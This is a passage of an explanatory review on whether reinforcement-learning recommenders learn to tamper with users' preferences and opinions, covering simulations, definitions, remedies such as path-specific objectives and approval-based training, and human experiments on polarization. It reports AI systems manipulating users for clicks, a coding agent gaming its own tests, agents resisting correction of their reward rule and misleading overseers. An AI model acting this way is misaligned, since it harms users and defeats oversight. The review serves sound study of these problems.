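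People can also carry out the selection step without a formal algorithm. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that when companies repeatedly train, retrain and tune systems that optimize short-term measures, this outer loop might itself push towards manipulative strategies that raise long-term profits. Engineers who keep whichever version did best last quarter are doing something similar to population-based training, but with fewer copies of the system.

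### Later work

Since 2022, researchers have more often studied how to steer opinions on purpose than whether a recommender trained for clicks will do so by accident. Chochlakis (2025), in *Using Recommendations to Reduce Opinion Polarization in Social Networks*, trained a deep Q-network to recommend content in small simulated networks with two opposing camps. The recommender was rewarded for reducing polarization and learned to do so without any information about how opinions change. In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024), a group of outside accounts, rather than the recommender, learns to move users towards a chosen opinion by posting content. As in Sparr's second and third versions, reinforcement learning in both studies could steer simulated opinions in whatever direction earned reward, but neither study tested whether rewarding engagement alone would lead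 to steering.

Chochlakis also compared discount factors of 0, 0.9 and 0.99. The recommender with a factor of 0 succeeded least often, though its learning still converged. When Chochlakis removed the target network (a slowly updated copy that stabilizes deep Q-learning), performance dropped sharply for the recommenders with factors of 0.9 and 0.99 but did not change for the one with a factor of 0. In these networks, a longer horizon made learning more fragile. If a platform switched to long-run rewards, its recommender might therefore become unreliable before it learned to manipulate users.

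Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) make a broader comparison of recommendation methods in *Understanding or Manipulation*. They first show each simulated user every item, one at a time, to find out what the user likes before any recommender is involved, and then train the recommenders. Methods that got more clicks tended to get a smaller share of them from items that users had originally favoured. Recommenders that took account of a user's recent behaviour changed preferences more than those that did not. Recommenders also became more manipulative when they were trained on data collected by a more manipulative system.

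This last finding suggests that manipulation can pass from one system to the next even if neither was trained for long-run reward. It does not show tampering, since a method can shift clicks away from people's original favourites either because the shift earns reward or just because what people see changes them. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023), for example, models a recommender that simply learns from clicks and users whose preferences grow stronger with each article they read.

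Recent recommenders also train on much more realistic simulated users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses simulated users who react to their own history. Changing a user's past five-star ratings in a category to one-star ratings changed the predicted engagement accordingly. The paper then compares recommenders by their total reward over ten turns. This setup closely resembles Carroll and colleagues' experiment with a learned user model, but simulated users can respond to their history without changing their preferences. The simulator may only be revising its estimate of what the user liked all along, in which case a recommender cannot tamper with the user's preferences. Ten turns also leave a recommender little time to make up the reward it would lose while changing a user.

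In a dissertation on recommender alignment, Carvalho trained policies to keep users on a simulated platform and found that they generally, "but not always", led to worse outcomes than policies aligned with users' goals.

The table compares the main experiments. "Extremes" means the ends of the political scale in simulations that have one, and in the others it means the region or type of user that brought the most reward.

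| Study | User model | Learner | Did extremes pay? | Did users reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Kasirzadeh | Opposing articles make partisans click more on their own side's content | Q-learning with a table, rewarded for clicks | Yes, at the mean polarization factor | Partisans became more partisan |
| Sparr, any click | Near articles attract and far ones repel; clicks depend on distance; users can leave | Deep Q-network | No | No, fewer users at the extremes |
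| Sparr, extreme clicks only | The same | Deep Q-network | Yes, by design of the reward | Yes, except for many centrists, who left |
| Carroll and colleagues | Users adapt to the content they expect; some preferences make choices less random | Policy network with a discount factor of 0.99 | Yes, at 270° on the circle | Yes, much less with the penalty |
| Krueger and colleagues | Top articles raise interest and change who comes back | Click predictor with population-based training | Yes, a more uniform audience was easier to predict | Yes, in both conditions, but faster with population-based training |
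| Chochlakis | Recommended content moves opinions in a divided network | Deep Q-network, rewarded for less polarization | No, by design of the reward | No, polarization fell |

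## How can a tampering incentive be told apart from a side effect?

A recommender can polarize its users heavily without tampering with them. The random recommender that Evans and Kasirzadeh used for comparison shows the strong-left user about ten right-wing articles in a session of 30. With the polarization factor p at its mean of 1.055, these articles raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing content from 0.4 to about 0.67 on average. The plan that best matches the trained recommender's three phases contains seven right-wing articles and raises the chance to only 0.58. So the random recommender polarizes this user more, although it doesn't use clicks to choose articles. It gets fewer extra clicks from this polarization than it could, because it shows many of the right-wing articles too late in the session.

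Polarization can be a side effect because it brings the recommender no reward, or because the reward it brings had no influence on the choice of articles, as with the random recommender. Everitt and colleagues' definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes the first case, since it requires that the change in opinions affect the reward. The second case can't be detected from a causal graph or from how far users' opinions moved, so detecting it requires comparing recommenders.

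### Polarization that earns nothing

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a platform that earns one point per click and keeps recommending the same kind of content. Opinions run from −1 to 1. After a click, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the current opinions of people around them and the position of the content.

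To leave out the social network, suppose the weights are 0.4 on the user's original opinion, 0.2 on their current one and 0.4 on the content. A neutral user who clicks on one post after another at position 1 moves from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.48 and 0.496, and settles at 0.5. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) gives the general result for a user who always clicks, which is that the opinion settles at

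ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀

where x₀ is the original opinion, u₀ the position of the content and η the weight of the original opinion (here 0.5).

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's "passive" users click with a fixed probability whatever their opinion. The platform changes their opinions substantially, but this doesn't affect its earnings.

A recommender can even lose reward by polarizing people. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give an example in which opinions run from 0 (no interest in a topic) to 1 (strong interest). Each recommendation r changes the opinion x to

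(1 − α)x + αr

and the recommender follows a fixed rule, showing content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, a user who starts at 0.52 is at 0.98 after 30 recommendations, and a user who starts at 0.48 is at 0.02. The rule involves no learning and no planning.

De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users over 30 steps, in 200 trials. Half the users started between 0.3 and 0.5 and half between 0.5 and 0.7. Replacing some recommendations with random content reduced polarization, but it also reduced engagement, which they take to be proportional to x × r.

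By that measure, the fixed rule is a poor way to get engagement. Content at 0 gets none from anyone. Content at 1 would immediately get more from every user and would also make every user more interested, so in this example a recommender that maximized this engagement, over any horizon, would show it to everyone. All the users would then move towards 1 and the polarization would disappear. The fixed rule polarizes users because it matches content to their current opinions.

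*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) uses a recommender with no reward. Its simulated users are 100 language-model agents, each with an opinion on remote work scored from −1 to 1. At each of 200 steps, one agent writes a post, and the language model updates the opinion of every agent that reads it. The recommender either adds 200 connections to the network before the start or shows each post to four extra agents. It favours agents that share connections with the writer, or that are close to the writer in both network and opinion.

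Averaged over ten runs, polarization (the variance of opinions) ended at 0.64 without recommendations. The four versions of the recommender raised it by 0.05 to 0.12, but they also caused agents to read more posts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues therefore stopped each run with a recommender once agents had read as many posts as in the runs without one, which took 113 steps on average. Polarization was then between 0.68 and 0.72. The largest increase fell from 0.12 to 0.08, and the other three were 0.04 or 0.05. Standard deviations between runs were about 0.15.

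Part of the original effect was therefore due to how much the agents read, regardless of which agents the recommender chose to show posts to. This makes sense because agents who read a post from the opposite side moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model, so more reading gave them more occasions to do so.

### Polarization that pays by accident

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, present a harder case, because extreme users do bring the simulated platform more engagement. They simulated 500 users of a video feed over 1,000 steps, with 50 runs for each setting and content at 21 positions between −1 and 1. The recommender scores each position by how often the user has liked content there, how much of it they watched and how popular it has recently been with all users. It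 is more likely to show content with a higher score next.

One setting controls how strongly the recommender favours high scores. At 2, the lowest value tested, content that scores 0.2 higher than an alternative is 1.5 times as likely to appear. At 20, the highest, it is 55 times as likely.

In a population that started out mostly neutral, a selective recommender increased the average distance from the mean opinion by 34% and the average squared opinion, their measure of radicalization, by 69%. The platform benefits from this, because the share of a video that a user watches is

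1 / (1 + e^(−5xc))

where x is the user's opinion and c the position of the content. A neutral user watches half of any video, while a user at 1 watches 99% of a video at 1.

The recommender's scores depend only on past responses and do not include any estimate of how a video will affect the user's later behaviour. Its radicalization of users was therefore a side effect, even though radicalized users watched more, which could suggest tampering if nothing else were known. The same recommender also made a population that began in two opposing camps *less* polarized. If the extra watch time from extreme users had been guiding its choices, it probably would not have moderated them.

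### The control run that Definition 2 calls for

Evans and Kasirzadeh's Definition 2, of exploiting user tampering, should distinguish a tampering incentive from a side effect. A recommender meets the definition if its learned policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

The definition compares what the two policies recommend for the same record, regardless of whether their sessions turn out differently. Under this definition, Davidson and Ye's recommender correctly counts as not exploiting tampering. If videos had no effect on opinions, users would respond differently over time and the records would diverge, but the recommender would still apply the same formula to any given record.

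For the simulated news feed, π′ is the policy that Q-learning would produce with p fixed at 1. The paper does not include that control run, so readers have to guess how many opposing articles the recommender would have shown anyway.

A recommender trained with p at 1 would probably still show partisans some opposing articles. Averaged over the five training users, the chance of a click on the first article is 22% for each of the three sources, so the recommender would have no clear reason to start with any one of them. It would therefore show partisans some opposing content before it could identify their leanings. Incomplete training could add a few more opposing articles. Both causes would affect the original run as well as this control run, so subtracting the control run's count of opposing articles from the original count would remove their effect. The code is public, and the control run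 requires changing only one number in the simulation.

No article can change the centrist user's opinions, but this user is only a partial control because centrists and partisans also have different tastes. Those tastes are a good reason for a recommender to treat the two users differently, even if nobody's opinions ever changed.

The ideal comparison would be with a partisan who has the same tastes as the strong-left user but doesn't react to right-wing articles. These unreactive partisans need a separate training run, because in a mixed population the recommender couldn't tell the two types apart until it had shown them several right-wing articles. The run with p = 1 provides this comparison.

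### What the definition gets wrong

Even with the control run, Definition 2 would give some wrong answers. A chance difference in a single state is enough to satisfy it, but comparing how often the two policies show opposing articles in actual sessions easily solves this problem. Two other problems are more serious.

The definition ignores the direction of the difference, so it also covers a recommender that changes its choices to influence users less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's "reactive" users click less once their opinion has moved too far from where it began. The neutral user from the earlier example might halve their chance of clicking each time their opinion is more than 0.3 from where it started. Content at 1 moves them past this limit with the first click, while content at 0.5 never does because their opinion settles at 0.25.

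Suppose also that content at 1 initially gets slightly more clicks. If content had no effect on opinions, a recommender that maximized long-run clicks would show content at 1. Because content does affect opinions, and users who drift too far stop clicking, the recommender would learn to show content at 0.5 instead. The policies differ, so by Definition 2 the recommender exploits user tampering, even though it learned to show the milder content because that content changes users less.

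Designers can also build this kind of restraint into the objective. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) analyses a recommender that is rewarded when content matches users' opinions and penalized for polarization and for moving opinions away from where they would settle without recommendations. If recommendations had no effect on opinions, the recommender's choices would not change either penalty, so it could ignore both and would choose different content. A recommender explicitly penalized for shifting users' opinions would therefore also count as tampering.

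The other serious problem is that a recommender may simply adapt to users who have already changed. A myopic recommender in the simulated feed gains nothing from changing anyone, because only the next click counts. But it does learn how likely that click is, and this depends on what earlier articles have done to the user. Suppose it has shown nine right-wing articles, all ignored, and two centrist articles, both clicked. Bayes' rule gives these chances of a click on the next article, with the five training users equally likely at the start:

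| Next article | If right-wing articles polarize left-wing users (p = 1.055) | If they have no effect (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 36% | 26% |
| Centrist | 30% | 30% |

The myopic recommender would show a left-wing article in the first world and a centrist one in the second. It would rarely reach this record except while exploring, but Definition 2 requires only that such a state exist. The result also contradicts Evans and Kasirzadeh's claim that tampering can appear in a recommender's policy only if it is "learnable", which by their Definition 1 requires an instrumental goal of affecting preferences. A myopic recommender has no such goal, yet by Definition 2 it exploits tampering.

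A better definition of user tampering would require that the recommender choose items that shift preferences more than the items it would otherwise have chosen, and that it do so because the shift increases its later reward.

### Comparisons that would isolate the incentive

No single comparison establishes both. The run with p at 1 comes closest, but it can't distinguish a recommender that changes users from one that adapts to changed users. Training a second, myopic recommender that is identical except for a discount factor of 0, as Carroll and colleagues did in their simulation, avoids that problem because both recommenders adapt to changed users.

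The weakness of the myopic twin is that planning ahead also gives a recommender a reason to find out who the user is. A long-run recommender may show a few extra opposing articles purely for the information. It is therefore best to train all four combinations. The table gives invented counts of right-wing articles shown to the strong-left user in a session:

| | Articles have no effect (p = 1) | Articles polarize (p = 1.055) |
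|---|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Long-run (γ = 0.999) | 4 | 9 |

Tampering accounts for five of the seven articles that separate the two recommenders in the right-hand column. The left-hand column shows that the other two come from planning ahead, probably to identify the user, without any effect on preferences. The myopic row checks for adaptation. If its count had also risen when p rose, the researcher would have to subtract that increase too.

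A tampering incentive has a threshold, so varying p and the session length can also help distinguish it from a side effect. With p at its mean, showing an opposing article increases the expected total reward only if at least 14 or 15 recommendations remain, depending on the user. In sessions of ten recommendations, a well-trained recommender should therefore show partisans opposing content only to identify them. If the long run of opposing content persisted in short sessions, something other than a tampering incentive would have to explain it.

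The important measure in these tests is the number of opposing articles the recommender chooses, because polarization increases with p under any recommender that shows such articles. The random recommender shows the strong-left user ten right-wing articles whatever the value of p, but the user ends the session far more partisan when p is 1.10 than when it is 1.01.

Researchers should also measure how many clicks the shift in preferences adds. They can stop a trained recommender from learning further and have it show the same sequence of articles twice, once with polarization (p = 1.055) and once without it (p = 1). In the plan of seven test articles, seven right-wing articles and sixteen left-wing ones, the strong-left user clicks on an average of 9.3 of the last sixteen with polarization and 6.4 without it, so the shift adds 2.9 clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing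 ones loses 2.1 clicks, which leaves a net gain of 0.8.

This comparison is close to the one that defines an instrumental control incentive. A positive result shows only that polarizing users increases clicks. The random recommender would also produce a positive result, since it too gets more clicks from polarized users. If polarization did not increase clicks, however, tampering could not explain the recommender's choices.

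Farquhar and colleagues separated the incentive from the side effect more directly in an experiment. They used Krueger and colleagues' content-recommendation environment, in which users become more interested in whatever they see and population-based training favours recommenders that benefit from this. They left the effect on users in place but changed how the selection step scored the recommenders. One version scored them as if users still had their original interests. Another used the interests that users would have developed under random recommendations. The recommenders still had to serve users whose interests had changed, but they got no credit for changing them.

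Over 100 runs, users' interests drifted less with these scores than with ordinary ones, while the recommenders were about equally accurate. The difference in drift is an estimate of how much the incentive caused. But interests still drifted without the incentive, and somewhat even when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the recommender with random choices. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows users the same topics, and in this environment that repetition alone is enough to change their interests.

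## Can the recommender be redesigned so that tampering does not pay?

A recommender gains nothing from changing its users if its reward leaves out the clicks that the change brings. Several proposed designs aim for such a reward. The hard part is working out what users would have clicked on if the recommender had not changed them. Evans and Kasirzadeh tested no remedy in their polarization simulation in either version of their paper, so the figures below for their simulated users again come from arithmetic on the published settings.

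### The case against a safe and profitable recommender

The 2021 preprint's claim that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable rests on two premises:

- The "user-focused assumption" is that the reward depends at least partly on how users visibly respond to a recommendation, for example by clicking, commenting or reading for longer.
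- The "temporal goal" is that the recommender should take account of how its present choice affects later rewards. This is the reason for using reinforcement learning in the first place.

Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that anyone who accepts both premises has to accept that a recommender can learn to tamper. To plan ahead, a recommender needs a record of users' responses, and this introduces a path by which recommendations can influence users' hidden preferences and, through them, later reward. This path is available at almost every point in a session.

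A company could remove the incentive to tamper by giving up either planning or rewards based on observed behaviour. It would have no reason to use reinforcement learning without planning, and changing the reward would mean no longer aiming for the engagement its business depends on. Researchers have suggested rewarding users' well-being instead, but Evans and Kasirzadeh find it implausible that commercial platforms would agree to drop engagement.

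The argument treats a recommender as unsafe if tampering is learnable, and by the paper's definition even a tiny incentive is enough. The commercial half of the argument relies on what companies want and doesn't estimate what a safe design would cost them. The paper's simulation suggests a modest loss. If the recommender spends seven recommendations identifying the strong-left user, it can expect about 11.9 clicks per session with tampering and 11.1 without. A platform would notice losing 7% of its clicks, but that would hardly make the business unviable.

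The premises also leave out a compromise, in which a company uses observed behaviour to model what users like, then rewards the recommender according to the model's predictions. The recommender can still plan ahead and its reward still reflects users' tastes, but the reward no longer depends on how users respond after the recommender has influenced them.

In the appendix to their preprint, Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude that the known fixes for reward tampering will not carry over to user tampering. In the 2023 conference version, they say that one of these fixes, a reward for predicted clicks, shows more promise, although they still see no "quick fix".

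### Rewarding predicted clicks

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks each post is predicted to get, rather than the clicks it actually gets. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The recommender still has an incentive to show posts the user is likely to enjoy, but changing the user's opinions no longer affects its reward, so the causal influence diagram no longer contains the path through those opinions.

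For the strong-left user, the best tampering plan is to show eleven right-wing articles followed by nineteen left-wing ones, which brings 14.8 actual clicks. The same plan scores only 11 × 0.1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.7 when clicks are predicted from the user's original preferences. Showing thirty left-wing articles scores 12.0 on either measure. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks would therefore do better by not tampering with this user.

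The obvious objection is that the model becomes outdated when users' interests change. Suppose a user becomes interested in politics for their own reasons and starts clicking on 50% of political posts instead of 10%. The old model still predicts 10%, so the recommender keeps showing cooking posts. Evans and Kasirzadeh raise this problem and ask how designers could update the model for such natural changes without also updating it for changes the recommender caused.

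An outdated model of a user's preferences can miss a new hobby, but it can also cause more serious harm. Carroll and colleagues consider a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a man's preferences as they were when training began. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the time, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. They call this "reward lock-in". Similarly, if a reader joined a news platform during an angry month, the recommender could keep catering to the preferences they had then.

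Designers could refresh the model of the user between sessions. Within a session, the recommender would still gain nothing by changing the user, as long as it did not plan past the next refresh. But the refreshed model would include any changes the last session caused in the user's tastes, and the recommender would then serve those tastes as if the user had always had them. Deciding which changes to accept is partly a moral question, which designers cannot settle by modeling clicks better. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system when people's preferences change. They find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious, in many settings so cautious that the system should do nothing.

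### How a click predictor can bring the influence back

A second objection concerns the data used to make the predictions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that companies commonly build such models from past user data, which already contain the effects of earlier recommendations.

The example of the invented singer from the start of this topic shows how this can happen. A user has a 40% chance of clicking on a cooking post, a 10% chance of clicking on the first post about the singer and a 50% chance of clicking on each later one. Suppose the company's records contain runs of ten posts of each kind. The singer runs averaged 4.6 clicks and the cooking runs 4, so a simple model predicts click rates of 46% and 40%. A recommender that receives these predicted rates as its reward will show singer posts and turn people into fans, even if it is myopic, because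 the predicted rate for singer posts already includes the extra clicks from fans.

Everitt and colleagues had foreseen the problem. They wrote that the model must predict whether the *original* user would click, and suggested training it to predict how each post would do if offered individually. In the example, the predicted rate for singer posts would then be 10%, and the recommender would keep recommending cooking posts.

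Kenton and colleagues object that the diagram looks the same in both cases. They add a second layer, with a node for the rule that governs each variable, such as the rule by which posts change opinions. An arrow between two of these nodes means that changing one rule would change the other. They then ask whether the recommender's policy would be different if people reacted to content differently. With the model trained on past runs, the policy would be different, because if singer posts created no fans, their predicted rate would be 10% and the recommender would not show them. Kenton and colleagues count this as influencing people in a goal-directed way, although the ordinary diagram has no path from opinions to reward.

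*Discovering Agents* concludes that incentive analysis based on diagrams can be trusted only if no such arrows lead into the rules behind variables other than the agent's decisions. It lists the preprint by Evans and Kasirzadeh among the applications this puts in doubt. The doubt is more serious for anyone who uses a diagram to declare a design safe than for Evans and Kasirzadeh, who used theirs mainly to argue that an incentive was possible. The paper partly corrects earlier work by Everitt, who is one of its authors.

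Offering posts individually is a good solution in a simulation, where every session starts with a new user. On a real platform, it would require many randomized recommendations, and it could not recover the tastes someone had before using the app for ten years. At best, the model would describe the person as they are now and protect them from further influence.

### Fixes borrowed from reward tampering

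Everitt, Hutter and colleagues designed four kinds of agent that should not tamper with their own scoring rule to gain reward. They compared these agents in a version of the diamond grid where the rule wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds until the agent passes a tile representing the user, who corrects the rule.

| Design | What the agent maximizes | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
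| Time-inconsistency-considering | Reward by its present rule, allowing for the fact that a new rule would change its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Time-inconsistency-ignoring | Reward by its present rule, planning as if the rule would never change | Does not avoid the correction, and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | Reward by the intended rule, which it infers from the user's feedback | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
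| Counterfactual | Reward by the rule that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Gathers diamonds |

An agent that takes into account future changes to its rule has a reason to prevent them, even when they are corrections. In a news feed, a similar recommender might try to keep readers' tastes as they are, so that its later versions would keep serving those tastes. The 2023 paper models its predicted-click reward on the other kind of agent, which ignores such changes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that Q-learning may naturally ignore them, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, may not.

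In the 2023 version, Evans and Kasirzadeh reject the other three designs because those designs rely on an assumption about the next state, which the paper calls "uninformativity", and a feed with hidden preferences violates it. The preprint rejects all four designs and calls the missing condition "privacy".

The reward-tampering paper treats privacy and uninformativity as separate assumptions. Privacy means that the rule the agent is currently using does not directly affect the world, and uninformativity means the same for the rule the designers intended. The time-inconsistency-ignoring design needs only privacy. A reader's preferences are like the rule in use because the agent can change them, but they violate privacy because they directly affect the next click. The preprint was therefore arguably right that even this design cannot be transferred as it stands. It becomes usable once designers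 replace the reader's live preferences with a fixed model, because the model does not affect what the reader does.

Evans and Kasirzadeh are too quick to discard the rest. When an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, but the method may still help. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues expect their assumptions to hold imperfectly in many settings and recommend judging the consequences case by case. The counterfactual design in particular can be adapted in an obvious way, by scoring recommendations according to the preferences the user would have developed under some harmless policy. Farquhar and colleagues developed a general method that includes this as a special case and does not require that hidden preferences have no effect on the next state.

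### Path-specific objectives

Their method gives the agent credit for some effects of its actions and not for others. The designers first decide which variable is "delicate", such as the user's political opinions. They choose a default action or policy and estimate how the opinions would develop under it. They then score every possible recommendation as if the opinions had developed in that way, while all its other effects remain. In the notation used earlier for instrumental control incentives, the agent maximizes

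E[ U(X_d) ]

where X is the user's opinions and d is the default. Because X_d is the same whatever the agent recommends, changing opinions cannot improve its score.

Here is the calculation for the first article shown to the strong-left user, with left-wing articles for the rest of the session and a left-wing article as the default:

| First article | Expected clicks | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
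| Left-wing | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Right-wing | 12.3 | 11.7 |

The right-wing article brings more clicks, but only because it changes the user. Without credit for that change, it simply costs 0.3 clicks.

A path-specific objective also prevents the recommender from increasing its reward by tampering to lengthen the session, which the predicted-click reward allows. If one right-wing article made the strong-left user stay for one extra left-wing article, the recommender would lose 0.3 predicted clicks on the first and gain 0.4 on the second, based on the user's original preferences. Tampering would then increase the predicted-click reward again. The path-specific objective also estimates the session's length as if the user's opinions had not changed, so the extra article adds nothing to the reward.

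The agent can also respond to changes that it did not set out to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with a path-specific objective is scored as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river anyway, for instance because the agent sometimes acts at random, it takes the short route. A recommender designed this way could follow a user's new interest in politics if it had some way to detect that interest. This answers much of the complaint about outdated models.

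### What happened to preference drift

Farquhar and colleagues tested this method in the environment of Krueger and colleagues, which has no political sides and no polarization rule. Besides the two scores based on original interests and on random recommendations, they tried a third, which assumes that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

All three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts. The random-recommendation baseline did slightly better than the other two, and none of the three added more than 15% to the training time. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, looked effective early on but ended with more drift as the recommenders became more accurate.

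The path-specific scores did not noticeably change how users' loyalty to the platform developed, which was the result Farquhar and colleagues wanted. They had classed users' interests as delicate and loyalty as something the recommender may influence, on the view that a service may try to win people over by being good but should not change their tastes to do so. Another designer might class loyalty as delicate too, particularly for an app that people struggle to stop using.

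Farquhar and colleagues use the idea of stability to explain the drift that remained. A delicate variable is stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Removing the incentive to influence a variable makes a system safe only if the variable is stable, and users' interests in this environment are not. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to be radicalizing, so a recommender with no incentive to radicalize anyone would still show it.

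The remedy would work better in the polarization simulation. There, the articles that partisans like leave them unchanged, and only the ones they mostly ignore make them more partisan. Once a recommender without the tampering incentive had identified a partisan, it would show almost nothing but harmless articles. If content from the user's own side were the polarizing kind, the same recommender would polarize people just by showing them what they like. The remedy works best where tampering means giving up immediate clicks, as it does in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated feed.

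### What the method requires

No experiment can measure a path-specific effect, except within a single time step. Researchers would need to observe someone who has read the right-wing article but holds the opinions they would have had after reading the left-wing one, which is impossible. Farquhar and colleagues note that the effect can be calculated in a simulation, or estimated with further assumptions. Designers also need the right causal graph and at least partial observations of the delicate variable, which are hard to get when the variable is a belief.

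Blocking influence can also block good influence. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) tests path-specific objectives in two two-player games. In a war game, the first player learned the honest policy when its influence over the second was cut. In the other game, the first player could earn reward only by influencing the second, so it learned nothing when that path was cut. A recommender for a language course or a public health campaign might have the same problem, since these services are meant to change the user.

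### Planning through approval

A newer proposal keeps the foresight but takes it out of the learning algorithm. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximize only

r(now) + r(approval)

for its current action. The first term is the ordinary immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can learn plans that the overseer understands and approves of, but it gets no credit for later rewards that nobody foresaw. They prove, with a causal influence diagram, that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

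In a news feed, the overseer could be an editor or a model trained on editors' ratings. The reward for showing the strong-left user a right-wing article would be 0.1 expected clicks plus the value the editor assigned to the article. The recommender would not learn to show a run of articles that the reader ignores if the editor saw no value in it. This offers a way around the preprint's dilemma, since the system can serve long-term aims without maximizing long-run clicks.

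The approval must not depend on what happened after the action. Suppose a company saved money by replacing the editor with an estimate of extra later clicks, learned from past sessions. At the start of a session, a right-wing article adds about 0.64 later clicks by polarizing the strong-left user, so its score would be 0.74, compared with 0.4 for a left-wing article. The recommender would tamper again, even though its designers believed it to be myopic. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their experiments when approval depended on outcomes.

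The method's three test environments involve writing code, assessing loan applications and moving blocks on a grid, so it is unclear how well it would work in a recommender. In the coding environment, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that wrote trivially easy tests, which its own programs then passed. The agent trained with an overseer's approval scored lower on the measured reward, but its programs worked better. However, an agent trained this way will not discover good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize, and it still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer. A recommender would also still have an incentive to make a single harmful recommendation that gets an immediate click.

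### Sharing the decision among stakeholders

A multi-stakeholder ensemble would combine several models, each scoring recommendations for a different party, such as users, publishers or the company. Whether this removes the incentive to tamper depends on what each model scores and how much its score counts.

Suppose one model estimates total clicks over the session and another scores the same session by the user's original preferences. For the strong-left user, opening with a right-wing article gains 0.34 on the first measure and loses 0.30 on the second. If the two are weighted equally, tampering still scores slightly higher than not tampering. It loses that advantage once clicks get less than about 47% of the weight. That threshold would shift with the polarization factor and the length of the session, so nobody could set the weights safely without first measuring how strongly recommendations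 change people. Adding a publisher's model that also values clicks would shift the total back towards tampering. The company would presumably choose the weights, and it has the same commercial interest in engagement that led Evans and Kasirzadeh to doubt that platforms would change their reward.

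## Do real people react to opposing views as the simulated users do?

Most experiments suggest that people don't react to opposing views as the simulated partisans do. Under the polarization rule, every partisan becomes more likely to click on their own side's content each time they see an item from the other side. The study on which the rule is based found that Republicans' stated opinions moved further to the right after a month of liberal messages, but found no clear change in Democrats. Later experiments have found little or no reaction of this kind in either party. Hardly any of this research measured how often people clicked on their own side's content, which is all the rule describes.

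### Opinions, feelings and clicks

Researchers distinguish two kinds of polarization. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines ideological polarization as a shift in opinions towards the extremes on a particular issue. Affective polarization is attachment to one's own party and dislike of the other. Someone's views on the minimum wage may stay the same while they come to dislike people who disagree.

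Evans and Kasirzadeh say that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but their simulated users consist only of click probabilities. In real people, opinions and clicks can change independently. A Republican who grows more conservative may click on more Fox News stories, or may click on no more than before because they already read all the political news they have time for. An experiment on opinions is therefore only indirect evidence about the simulation's rule for how click probabilities change.

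### The experiment behind the rule

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017, participants rated their agreement with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale. A week later, the researchers offered a random subset of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and nonprofit groups on the other side, but participants did not know this when they agreed to follow it. The researchers used paid weekly quizzes to check whether they were reading the messages. After the month, participants rated the same ten statements again.

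The table shows how far people moved towards their own side, in points on the seven-point scale. The 95% intervals come from the published estimates and t-values.

| Group | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the account | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| Those who followed it all month | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) |
| Those who answered every quiz question correctly | 0.60 (0.14 to 1.06) | 0.14 (−0.23 to 0.51) |

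The Republicans' shift is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). The Democrats' estimated shift is also towards their own side, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

The simulation treats left and right alike, which these results do not support. Bail and colleagues predicted before the experiment that any backlash would be stronger among conservatives. Their estimates fit the prediction but do not firmly establish it, because the gap between the parties is 0.10 points, about 1.9 standard errors. The Democrats may have reacted in the same way but more weakly, or not at all.

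The larger figures in the last row of the table come from attributing the whole effect of the offer to the people who complied. For example, about 38% of the Republicans who got the offer answered some but not all of the quiz questions correctly. Dividing 0.12 by 0.38 gives 0.31, the published estimate for that group. The estimates would rise in this way even if the hundredth message had no more effect than the tenth, so they don't show that people who read more messages shifted more, as the rule would predict.

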